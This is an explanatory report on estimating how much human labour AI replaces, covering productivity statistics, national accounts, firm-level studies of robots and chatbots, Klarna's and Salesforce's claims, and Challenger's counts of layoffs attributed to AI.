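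If the AI service cost $2.9 million, the TFP gain would be only 0.1 percent, but the insurer would still have replaced 50 people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. These technologies displace people without saving enough money to raise demand for the remaining work, so small productivity gains don't mean that displacement is small.

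Daron Acemoglu applied the formula to the whole US economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from the estimate that about 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, were exposed to AI. Only 23 percent of those, he assumed, would be profitable to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments with AI assistants had found average labor savings of about 27 percent. Since labor is a little over half of the cost of a task, he put the overall cost saving at 14.4 percent. The result is

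0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu considered even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and lowered it to 0.53 percent. In human terms, a 27 percent saving on 4.6 percent of tasks is about 1.2 percent of all labor. With 160 million workers, that would be the work of roughly 2 million people.

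This forecast predates AI agents. The experiments gave people a chatbot for jobs such as writing and customer support, and the 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, a different technology. Neither input describes a system that can finish a day's programming by itself. The multiplication is still useful, because a reader can replace the inputs:

| Tasks affected | Labor saved on those tasks | TFP gain over ten years |
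|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 19.9% | 80% | 8.5% |

The 80 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude, and it doesn't account for time spent checking. The value in the last row is almost 13 times the value in the first. Most of the disagreement among forecasters is about these two inputs.

Economists at the bank BMO report that Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.1 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and 1.8 points to annual growth in labor productivity. The TFP gain would come to about 11 percent over ten years. Early in 2026, Anthropic lowered its labor productivity estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic scenarios and that most private-sector economists expect only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

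Scenarios that allow for faster progress vary widely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figures for US GDP in 2030 run from $34.1 trillion in a modest case to $44.4 trillion in an extreme one, in which capital receives a larger share of output than workers do. The economics blog Money and Banking describes a survey in which economists put the probability of rapid progress by 2030 at 14 percent. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of 2026's advances, and the survey counted a capability only once a machine could do the work as cheaply and dependably as a person.

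### The productivity record in 2025 and 2026

US productivity has grown faster than it did in the 2010s. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), the economy grew by around 2.5 percent a year over the three years to early 2026, even though employment had almost stopped growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth in nonfarm business at 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with averages of 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947.

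The quarterly figures are much noisier. In November 2026 the first estimate of third-quarter productivity growth was an annual rate of 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, mainly because new data showed more output. The revision also raised growth over the full year from 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) to 2.4 percent.

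The Ball State formula turns these percentages into jobs. For every 100 million workers, the answer depends on how much productivity growth the analyst regards as normal:

| Productivity growth regarded as normal | Jobs "replaced" in a year, first estimate | Jobs "replaced" in a year, revised |
|---|---|---|
| None (the Ball State assumption) | 2.1 million | 2.4 million |
| 1.5%, the average of 2007–2019 | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
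| 2.2%, the average since 1947 | −0.1 million | 0.2 million |

The revision alone added 0.3 points, more than four times the annual gain in Acemoglu's forecast. If he is right, the effect of AI will be too small to detect in these data. An effect of one point a year, as Anthropic expects, would be visible in a few years, but economists would still need to show that AI caused it.

So far there is little evidence that AI has raised national productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small. They think the recent pickup probably reflects forces that predate generative AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. In the accompanying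 Kansas City Fed (2026) charts, AI adoption explains about 19 percent of the differences in productivity growth between industries, but less than 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry added to the national pickup.

Changes in the workforce can also raise average output per hour. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, points to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is low in those industries, so the average rose even though no remaining worker produced more. A sharp fall in temporary employment had the same effect.

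Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown more slowly than labor productivity. A statistical model from the San Francisco Fed estimates the probability that the economy has entered a period of high productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the estimate was 57 percent using labor productivity but 21 percent using TFP. The difference suggests that workers have gained more equipment and software, while the economy has not yet become much better at turning labor and capital into output.

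Federal Reserve economists estimate, according to Axios, that AI-related investment added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a rate of 2.1 percent. Building a data center counts as output before its chips are put to use. Part of the growth in output per hour could therefore reflect investment in AI rather than work done by AI.

### How national accounts record AI

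National accounts record AI services as a product but don't count the work AI does as labor. When the insurer pays $1 million for its AI service, the payment is an intermediate input, like electricity. Statisticians subtract it from the insurer's value added and count it in the AI company's output. Together the two firms still produce $100 million. The labor statistics no longer include the claims handlers' hours and add nothing for the AI's work, so output per hour rises by about 5 percent if the AI company needs hardly any extra staff.

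If the insurer had sent the claims to a foreign call center, US hours would have fallen by the same amount. The payment would have been recorded as an import, but so would a payment to a foreign AI company. An analyst could not tell from the fall in hours or the $1 million that software did the work of 50 people.

Spending on AI that lasts for years counts as investment, including spending on chips, data centers and, as New Space Economy (2026) explains, a customer-service application that a telecommunications company commissions from a software firm. The AI in that application adds to its value, but the accounts do not list it separately. Software that a company writes for itself has no sale price, so statisticians generally value it by adding up what it cost to make. If coding agents halve that cost, recorded investment may also halve even though the company gets the same software, unless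 the price index falls as well.

Statisticians at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, cannot simply look up AI's share. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the underlying tables have no category for AI alone, though they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. Trade data mix AI chips with other chips. The BEA could build a satellite account for AI, which would measure that slice of the economy across many industries, as it has for tourism and outdoor recreation. It would have to split the mixed categories using outside information, such as chip makers' financial reports. Highfill and colleagues expect that new official data collection would take many years.

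No agency collects prices specifically for AI products, which is also a gap in the data, so economists use substitutes. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) used Korean semiconductor export prices as a proxy for memory prices. For AI services, the choice of price index could greatly change measured output. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP, and that its quality-adjusted output grew roughly 2,600 percent a year. They urge statistical agencies to start satellite accounts for AI now.

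A tiny sector that grows 27-fold in a year can dominate any total that includes it, which is the problem Houseman found with computers. The growth rate would also be a poor guide to replaced labor, because most of the increase comes from more efficient algorithms, faster chips and larger data centers. For example, cutting the cost of answering a customer question to a tenth does not mean that a model replaces ten times as many people.

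In June 2026 the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026). The agency's website still lists them as planned for 2026, now under the administration's term "super intelligence". They will cover the production of AI, including data centers, algorithms and energy, so they could show how much the country spends on supplying AI labor, but they are not designed to measure how much human work AI does for its customers.

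### Delays and unmeasured investment

New technology often takes years to raise productivity. Heavy spending on information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s brought little measurable improvement at first (Fortune, 2026). One explanation is that firms have to reorganize before new machines are of much use, and statisticians count the cost of reorganizing but not the value it creates.

Suppose AI lets 95 people do the work of a 100-person firm, and the firm assigns the other five to redesigning its procedures around AI agents. Sales and hours stay the same, so measured productivity does not change, although AI has already replaced five people's work. A year later the redesign is finished and the five leave. Measured productivity then rises by about 5 percent, although AI took over no new work that year. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity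 J-curve, because measured productivity can dip before it rises. Surveys that ask firms to estimate the time saved could show the gain earlier, but those estimates also have errors.

Economists recognized the productivity boom of the 1990s only after it was well under way. Labor productivity started to pull ahead of TFP around the middle of 1996, much as it has in recent years. When the San Francisco Fed reran its model with data that stopped in 1997, the probability of a high-growth period was rising on both measures, but not enough to confirm that one had begun. Even this test overstates what forecasters could have detected at the time, because it used revised data that were not available in 1997.

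## Studies of firms that adopt robots or AI

National productivity figures average together firms that automate and firms that do not. Researchers can look for a technology's effects sooner by comparing firms that have adopted it with similar firms that have not. They have done this for robots in several countries and, more recently, for generative AI.

Manufacturers that buy robots usually add jobs, although researchers have found that each robot reduces employment in US local labor markets. This is partly because adopters take business from their competitors, and a study of adopters alone leaves out the jobs that competitors lose.

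### How the comparison works

These studies usually rely on a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one group of firms buys robots and grows from 100 to 112 employees each over four years, while similar firms without robots grow from 100 to 105. The estimated effect of the robots is the difference, seven jobs per firm. The firms without robots serve as the counterfactual, so the method assumes that the robot buyers would also have grown to 105 without robots.

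That assumption often fails, because firms that are already doing well are more likely to automate. A manufacturer that wins a big contract may buy robots and hire people for the same reason, and in a simple comparison the robots would appear to have created the new jobs. Firms that use AI also differ from other firms. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes Census Bureau surveys and describes these firms as more often large or young, with higher productivity and pay.

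*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year, which covered some 5,500 different firms between 1990 and 2016. Every four years, the survey recorded whether each firm used robots. Almost 100 firms that started without robots stayed in the survey throughout. Of these, the firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased employment by more than 50 percent over the next 18 years, while those that never used robots cut it by more than 20 percent.

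Koch and colleagues could not treat this gap as the effect of robots, because the firms that adopted robots had higher output even before adopting them. They compared each firm with its own past and controlled for industry-wide events. They also estimated each firm's probability of adopting robots from its sales, growth, productivity, exports and other traits, and gave more weight to firms whose choice was unlikely given that estimate. An adopter with a 20 percent probability counts five times, while one with an 80 percent probability counts 1.25 times. This weighting makes adopters and non-adopters similar in the traits used for the estimate.

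After these corrections, robots raised a firm's output by almost 25 percent and its employment by about 10 percent within four years. An adopter therefore needed about 12 percent fewer workers per unit of output, but it employed more people because its output grew so much.

Some of this growth may still have nothing to do with robots. Koch and colleagues checked whether firms that would be using robots four years later were already growing faster. Without the corrections, those firms had about 7 percent more output than expected. With the reweighting, the estimate was still about 7 percent, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They take this as a sign that they have dealt with the problem, but the evidence is weak because the estimate became less certain without shrinking.

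### Jobs taken from competitors

Estimates of how robots affect the firms that adopt them leave out the effects on other firms. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied both adopters and other firms in France. They identified robot buyers from a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax deductions. Of 55,390 manufacturers, the 598 that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 made up 1 percent of firms but 20 percent of manufacturing employment.

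Hours worked grew 10.9 percent more at adopters than at other firms, close to the Spanish result. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, the difference fell to 5.4 percent.

They then measured how much each firm competed with robot buyers. A firm that sells only in an industry where robot buyers make 30 percent of sales has a score of 30 percent. They compared firms in the same main industry whose other products faced different amounts of this competition. A firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent for every 10 percentage points added to its score.

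Adopters had about a fifth of the market on average. At that share, their own growth raised industry employment by 0.7 percent, and losses at competitors lowered it by 3.9 percent, for a net decline of 3.2 percent. The size of this decline is uncertain because, given the standard error, competitors may have lost between 0.4 and 4.6 percent of their jobs for each 10 percentage points of adoption. At the low end, their losses would roughly offset the adopters' gains.

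Studies of other countries also find losses at competitors. In Spain, firms without robots lose 10 percent of their jobs when robot users account for half of their industry's sales, and they are more likely to close. *Robots and Work*, a study of US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, finds that plants that adopted robots increased employment by 15 percent relative to similar plants that did not. Non-adopters lost jobs, and the effect on industry employment was negligible.

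### Why firm effects do not add up

Suppose an industry has 250 jobs, 100 at firms that are about to buy robots and 150 at their rivals. The adopters then gain 10 jobs and the rivals lose 15.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 100 | 110 | +10 (+10%) |
| Rivals | 150 | 135 | −15 (−10%) |
| Whole industry | 250 | 245 | −5 (−2%) |

A study of the adopters alone would report a gain of 10 jobs. A difference-in-differences study would report a gain of 20, because it assumes that the adopters would have shrunk by 10 percent like their rivals. But the rivals shrank because of the robots, so the more business adopters take from their rivals, the larger the job gain this comparison attributes to robots.

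Firm estimates therefore cannot simply be added up to get a national figure. Even the net loss of five jobs applies only to the industry and, like the French estimate of 3.2 percent, leaves out jobs that cheaper products may create in other industries.

### Following workers instead of firms

A firm's headcount also doesn't show changes in who works there. A factory that dismisses ten machine operators and hires ten technicians employs as many people as before, but ten people have lost their jobs. In France, production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 percentage points at firms that bought robots, compared with other firms. In Spain, employment at such firms rose for both low-skilled and high-skilled workers.

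James Bessen and coauthors studied how automation affects workers in the Netherlands by linking firms' survey answers about automation, including kinds other than robots, to data on their workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, cite this research for the possibility that firms with new tools hire new people at the expense of existing staff, even if total employment stays the same.

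Koch and colleagues found no reliable link between robots and large cuts in the regular workforce at Spanish firms. Their survey covers only significant reductions, so it would miss a factory that replaced its operators one at a time.

### Chatbots at Danish workplaces

Robot purchases appear in invoices and customs records, but chatbots are cheap and employees can use them without telling anyone, so researchers have to decide what counts as adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly payroll records through December 2024.

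In the study of workplaces, adopters are employers that explicitly encourage staff to use chatbots, as about 43 percent did. They differ less from other employers than robot buyers differ from other firms. Employers' size, age, productivity and other observable traits explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. They already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so without the earlier records, the gap could be mistaken for an effect of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in users' earnings or hours relative to non-users after ChatGPT's release, and they rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

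The study found no effect at the workplace level either. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged AI use moved in line with those elsewhere, again within 2 percent. The share of early-career workers didn't change by more than a third of a percentage point. An earlier version of the study ruled out effects on earnings and hours above 1 percent, according to FlowingData (2025), so the current estimates are more cautious.

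The two groups of workplaces differed less in chatbot use than their labels suggest. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one for work and 7 percent did so daily. Where employers encouraged use but provided no software or training, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. If each daily user saved one hour in an eight-hour day, other users saved nothing, and employers cut staff to match, the extra 11 percent of workers who use chatbots daily would reduce total hours by only 1.4 percent. With a margin of 2 percent, the study could have missed this reduction, even though employers would have turned all the saved time into staff cuts.

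Employers that provide software and training as well as encouragement give a stronger test, because 28 percent of their workers use chatbots daily. By the same calculation, employment at these workplaces should fall by 2.6 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect, which is some evidence against full conversion, although these workplaces make up less than a third of those that encourage chatbot use.

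The results also do not rule out an effect on young workers. Early-career workers made up about 8 percent of employment, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If every workplace that encouraged chatbot use had the largest decline consistent with the estimates, chatbots would explain 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points, or nearly a quarter of the fall, though Humlum and Vestergaard describe it as a small fraction. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* calculates a ratio of job losses to saved time of 0.34 to 0.36 for the Danish study, assuming that only young workers lose jobs.

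Like the comparison of US commuting zones, a comparison of workplaces misses any effect common to both groups, a gap economists call the "missing intercept". If Danish employers hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to improve, and those that encouraged chatbots cut hiring as much as those that did not, the estimate would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that any such effect is small, because the 11 occupations accounted for a stable 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark and 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had not affected their pay. Neither check would reliably detect a hiring freeze for young people, because young people work a small share of total hours and the survey included only people who had jobs.

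The survey found much larger changes in what people do at work. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent some of the time saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Chatbots also created work, such as drafting company rules for AI. Reviewing AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work from AI, mostly because their students used it. An estimate of replaced hours that counted only the time users saved would miss this extra work.

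### US firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used a stricter test for adoption and found a large effect. They searched 199 million US job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to identify postings for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one such job by March 2025.

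Hosseini and Lichtinger classified 10,433 of 281,111 firms, or 3.7 percent, as AI adopters. The adopters had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms. The researchers tracked employment using online résumés of about 65 million workers and divided jobs into junior and senior.

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9 percent behind within six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had for years. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm also gave a gap of about 9 percent, so a general slump at adopters cannot explain the result. The decline was concentrated in occupations with high exposure to AI. Tasks that AI could do also became rarer in adopters' junior job postings, though this result is only marginally significant.

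Most of the decline came from hiring. Compared with other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, while 1.1 fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80 percent, based on an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter, but that average appears to cover all the firms in the sample, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25 percent of their own junior hiring. This estimate also fits the 9 percent figure better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8 percent of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

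The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when only about 500 of the 10,433 firms had posted an integrator job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work later. In that case, jobs disappeared before AI had replaced any hours of work, and some could return if AI performs worse than expected. But when they dated adoption from each firm's first integrator posting, they found no decline in junior employment in the eight quarters before it and an 8 percent decline in the eight quarters after. This supports the view that adoption caused the decline, but it fits poorly with the idea that firms cut hiring in advance.

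Something other than AI may have reduced junior hiring at the firms that adopted it. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 was responsible, and found that adopters had not cut jobs more than other firms after earlier unexpected rate increases. Remote work is another possible cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which remote work can explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed jobs. More than half of the adopters are in information or professional services, where remote work is common. Controls for industry trends would remove only part of the effect of remote work.

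The 9 percent estimate treats firms whose staff use AI without a specialist as non-adopters, so it is too low if those firms also hired fewer juniors. It is too high if other firms hired the juniors whom adopters no longer wanted. Nine percent of 226 juniors per firm across 10,433 firms is about 212,000 jobs, but this is not an estimate of jobs lost in the United States.

### What the two AI studies can say about agents

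The Danish and American results differ on young workers. A third of a percentage point is about 4 percent of the early-career share in Denmark, so a 9 percent drop like the American one would have shown up there. The most likely reason is that the studies define adoption differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to rebuild the firm's procedures around AI, and it may have little effect on hiring.

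Neither study provides much evidence about AI agents, because the Danish records end in December 2024 and the American ones in March 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention more relevant research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton on firms that adopted the AI coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. That research uses detailed records of engineers' work to measure productivity, the division of tasks and collaboration.

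Comparing adopters with non-adopters will also become harder as adoption spreads. By late 2024 only about 6 percent of the Danish workplaces prohibited chatbots, and many people used them without encouragement. Once nearly every firm uses agents, the few that don't will be too unusual to serve as a counterfactual. Researchers will then have to compare firms by how much work their agents do, which a yes-or-no question about adoption doesn't measure.

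## What employers and workers report

Asking employers and workers is faster than comparing firms, which depends on records that reach researchers months or years late. Companies announce how much work their AI does, employers give reasons when they cut jobs, and managers and staff answer surveys about what AI has changed. These people know things that payroll records leave out, such as why a post stayed empty. But they may gain from giving one answer over another, and most questions require them to guess what would have happened without AI.

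### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna's claim that its assistant does the work of 700 agents shows how such a figure can change over time. At the launch, Klarna (2024) also said that the assistant handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats and would add about $40 million to its profit that year. It said customers were finishing their errands in less than two minutes, down from 11.

The 11 minutes describes the customer's time better than the agent's, because human agents often handle several chats at once and some of that time was probably spent waiting. If agents had worked 11 minutes on each of the 2.3 million conversations, the total would be about 420,000 hours, or the work of 2,600 agents at 160 hours a month, so the estimate of 700 agents can't be based on 11 minutes of work per conversation.

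Siemiatkowski's explanation to CBS News suggests that Klarna looked at how many agents it needed from its suppliers. It had needed 3,000 on average, he said, and now needed a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers and what it now expected to pay, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. The counterfactual was therefore Klarna's own plan. If the plan allowed for more inquiries than customers would have sent, the estimate counts the forecasting error as savings from the assistant.

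A fall in Klarna's demand for agents did not necessarily put anyone out of work. The blog veda.ng (2026) cites a report in the trade paper American Banker in which Klarna clarified that the figure of 700 was an equivalent, not an immediate cut in headcount, and that suppliers could move the agents to other clients. Klarna had cut about 800 of its own staff in 2022, but Siemiatkowski told CBS News that this followed a change in investors' mood and that none of the 800 worked in customer service.

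According to CX Foundation (2026), by February 2026 Klarna had deleted the original press release, and Siemiatkowski was saying that nobody at the company had lost a job. His statement does not cover the suppliers' agents, whose work the assistant took over.

Klarna has raised its figure since the launch, although the number of cases it is based on seems to have fallen. In 2025 Siemiatkowski told the newsletter Big Technology that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, work that about 800 people used to do.

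| | Volume per month | Worker-equivalent | Cases per agent | Minutes per case, at 160 hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, 2024 | 2.3 million conversations | 700 | 3,290 | 2.9 |
| A year later | 1.3 million errands | 800 | 1,625 | 5.9 |

At the first month's rate, 1.3 million cases would be the work of only about 400 agents. One errand may take several conversations, which would explain some of the difference. The assistant also took on harder questions, such as why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service. Klarna may have had good reasons for both conversions, but doubling the time per case affects the worker-equivalent more than any change in the amount of work the assistant did.

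### The return to hiring people

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organizing its customer service and had ended up with lower quality. The change that followed was smaller than many readers assumed. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna had two new agents in a pilot scheme in which freelancers choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do. A spokesperson said that, apart from hiring these freelancers, the company was still not replacing employees who left. According to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski also planned to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long run and to offer human help as a "VIP experience".

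The admission of lower quality can be consistent with Klarna's statement that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that AI handles the simple, repetitive questions and passes the harder ones to people. The satisfaction scores would then cover easy cases for the assistant and difficult ones for the agents. If people had answered the easy cases too, their average score might have been higher than the assistant's.

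Klarna reported in its results for the third quarter of 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Its customer service and operations costs still rose to $50 million that quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users grew by 32 percent over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10 percent, from 49 to 44 cents. This drop is consistent with a real saving from the assistant, but cheaper suppliers or fewer complaints could also have caused it.

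Klarna probably buys much less human customer service than it would without its AI assistant, but nobody outside the company can check whether the reduction is closer to 400 agents or 853.

### Other companies' claims

In 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said he had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents meant he needed fewer people. The company then explained that it had stopped refilling support posts and had moved hundreds of employees to other departments, such as sales. The drop of 4,000 therefore describes actual posts, unlike Klarna's figure of 700, but it doesn't show how many people lost their jobs or how large the department would have been without the agents.

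Airbnb reports that its AI agents handle 30 percent of support tickets (CX Today, *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets*). The share of working hours they replace may differ. If each automated ticket would have taken a person five minutes and each of the others takes 20, the AI has replaced only about 10 percent of the department's working time.

Klarna and Airbnb have announced how much of their caseload AI handles. Outsiders could calculate the replaced hours only if the companies also published how long staff used to spend on such cases and how many hours staff now spend supervising the AI and fixing its mistakes.

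### How Challenger counts layoffs blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason employers give. HR Dive reports that the firm's researchers use public statements and government filings. AI has had its own category since 2023.

| Period | Announced cuts that employers blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
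|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The 2026 total for cuts attributed to AI comes from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). It is 2.6 times the 2025 figure. AI's share of all cuts rose faster, more than quadrupling, because employers announced fewer other cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts at 692,510 through November, down 41 percent from a year earlier. Government cuts fell by 92 percent and accounted for more than half of that decline. If all announced cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 percent.

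Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's cumulative total at the end of October was about 193,000. The totals are close, but both rely on employers' announcements, so an error in employers' explanations for layoffs would affect them equally.

Even the 2026 total is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million US workers, but the count shows which companies connect layoffs with AI. In November, insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, the industry's highest monthly total on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor. Until then, technology companies had made most of the announcements linking layoffs to AI.

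### Why the count can be too high

The monthly figures fell by 97 percent between May and October and then rose almost 17-fold in a month. A few large companies can move the count by choosing when to announce a plan and how to explain it, so the drop does not mean that AI systems became less useful.

CME Group (2026) warns that the Challenger report doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones. The November figures probably include an example. Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company based in Ohio, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among its reasons. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month and Ohio employers announced 15,790, and this one plan probably accounts for most of both figures. If so, cuts that will be spread over several years were counted in a single month. Some announced cuts never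 happen.

The categories also appear to give each job cut only one reason, because Human Resources Director adds the cuts blamed on AI to those blamed on economic conditions as if no cut were in both groups. If a company blames 1,000 layoffs on weak sales, high interest rates and AI, counting them all under AI overstates its role, and counting none understates it.

Employers can also gain from blaming layoffs on AI, which is a better excuse than overhiring. Veda.ng quotes the head of a recruiting-software company, who warns that "AI" has become a shorthand that investors like. This incentive does not prove that any particular announcement is false, but it makes an employer's stated reason weaker evidence than a measured change in work.

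Some companies may cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later, and others cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. A company that dismisses 100 marketers and spends their salaries on chips has cut 100 jobs because of AI, even if AI does none of their work. It would be reasonable to include those jobs in a count of layoffs caused by AI, but not in an estimate of the hours of work AI has replaced.

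Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that labor data do not show mass replacement of workers by AI. She is right about the economy as a whole, but that doesn't settle whether AI caused the cuts that employers blame on it. Even if AI had caused all 142,393 of them, the effect on national employment would be barely noticeable.

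### Why the count can be too low

In the first half of 2025, Challenger's firm counted about 20,000 job cuts from technology-related causes such as automation, but only 75 that employers explicitly blamed on AI. Challenger told HR Dive that more companies were using the phrase "technological update", and he suspected that this hid some AI layoffs. The firm has since labeled such cuts "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Counting all of the roughly 20,000 cuts as AI layoffs would have multiplied the AI total for those six months by more than 250.

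The *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* from Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI. Nearly all of them must date from the second half of the year, because employers attributed only 75 cuts to AI in the first half. It is hard to believe that AI eliminated 75 jobs in six months and more than 54,000 in the next six. Employers probably became more willing to cite AI as a reason for cuts.

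Employers can also have reasons to avoid attributing layoffs to AI. According to Veda.ng, the language-learning company Duolingo faced public criticism for a policy of using AI before contractors. A company that sells to consumers may prefer to call AI-related layoffs a restructuring.

A larger omission is work that disappears without a layoff. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's count misses hiring freezes, jobs that a company never advertises, and teams that shrink as people leave. Such a count would miss Klarna, because the company reduced its own staff by attrition and its customer-service agents worked for other companies. It would also miss Salesforce's unfilled posts.

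In June, Goldman's economists used a model to estimate the wider effect, and put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in industries that AI affects. Their count of layoffs averages about 5,000 a month over 42 months. The two figures cover different periods and the model includes offsetting job gains, so the gap between them is not an estimate of unfilled posts. It does show that a layoff count can be lower than the number of jobs lost, even if every employer is honest.

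New York State requires employers to give advance notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a question about whether technological innovation or automation is a reason. As of early 2026, journalists had found no employer that answered yes, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among the companies that filed notices. During the same period, Challenger recorded tens of thousands of AI-related job cuts nationwide.

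One possible reason is that few of the layoffs in New York had anything to do with AI. Another is that companies see more risk in citing automation on a government form than in a press release. Executives can promise investors that AI will make the company leaner, while their lawyers see no benefit in mentioning automation on an official notice that employees may read. Because wrong answers carry no penalty and are not audited, the count could be zero under either explanation.

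### What firms tell surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also include firms that have made no announcement. The largest regular source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Goldschlag, it samples about 1.2 million businesses in panels of around 200,000 and produces new results every two weeks. Only 10 to 15 percent respond, but that is still 20,000 to 30,000 responses per panel.

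The survey is quick, but its results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed the question from whether a business used AI "in the production of goods and services" to whether it used AI "in any business function", and the share that said yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

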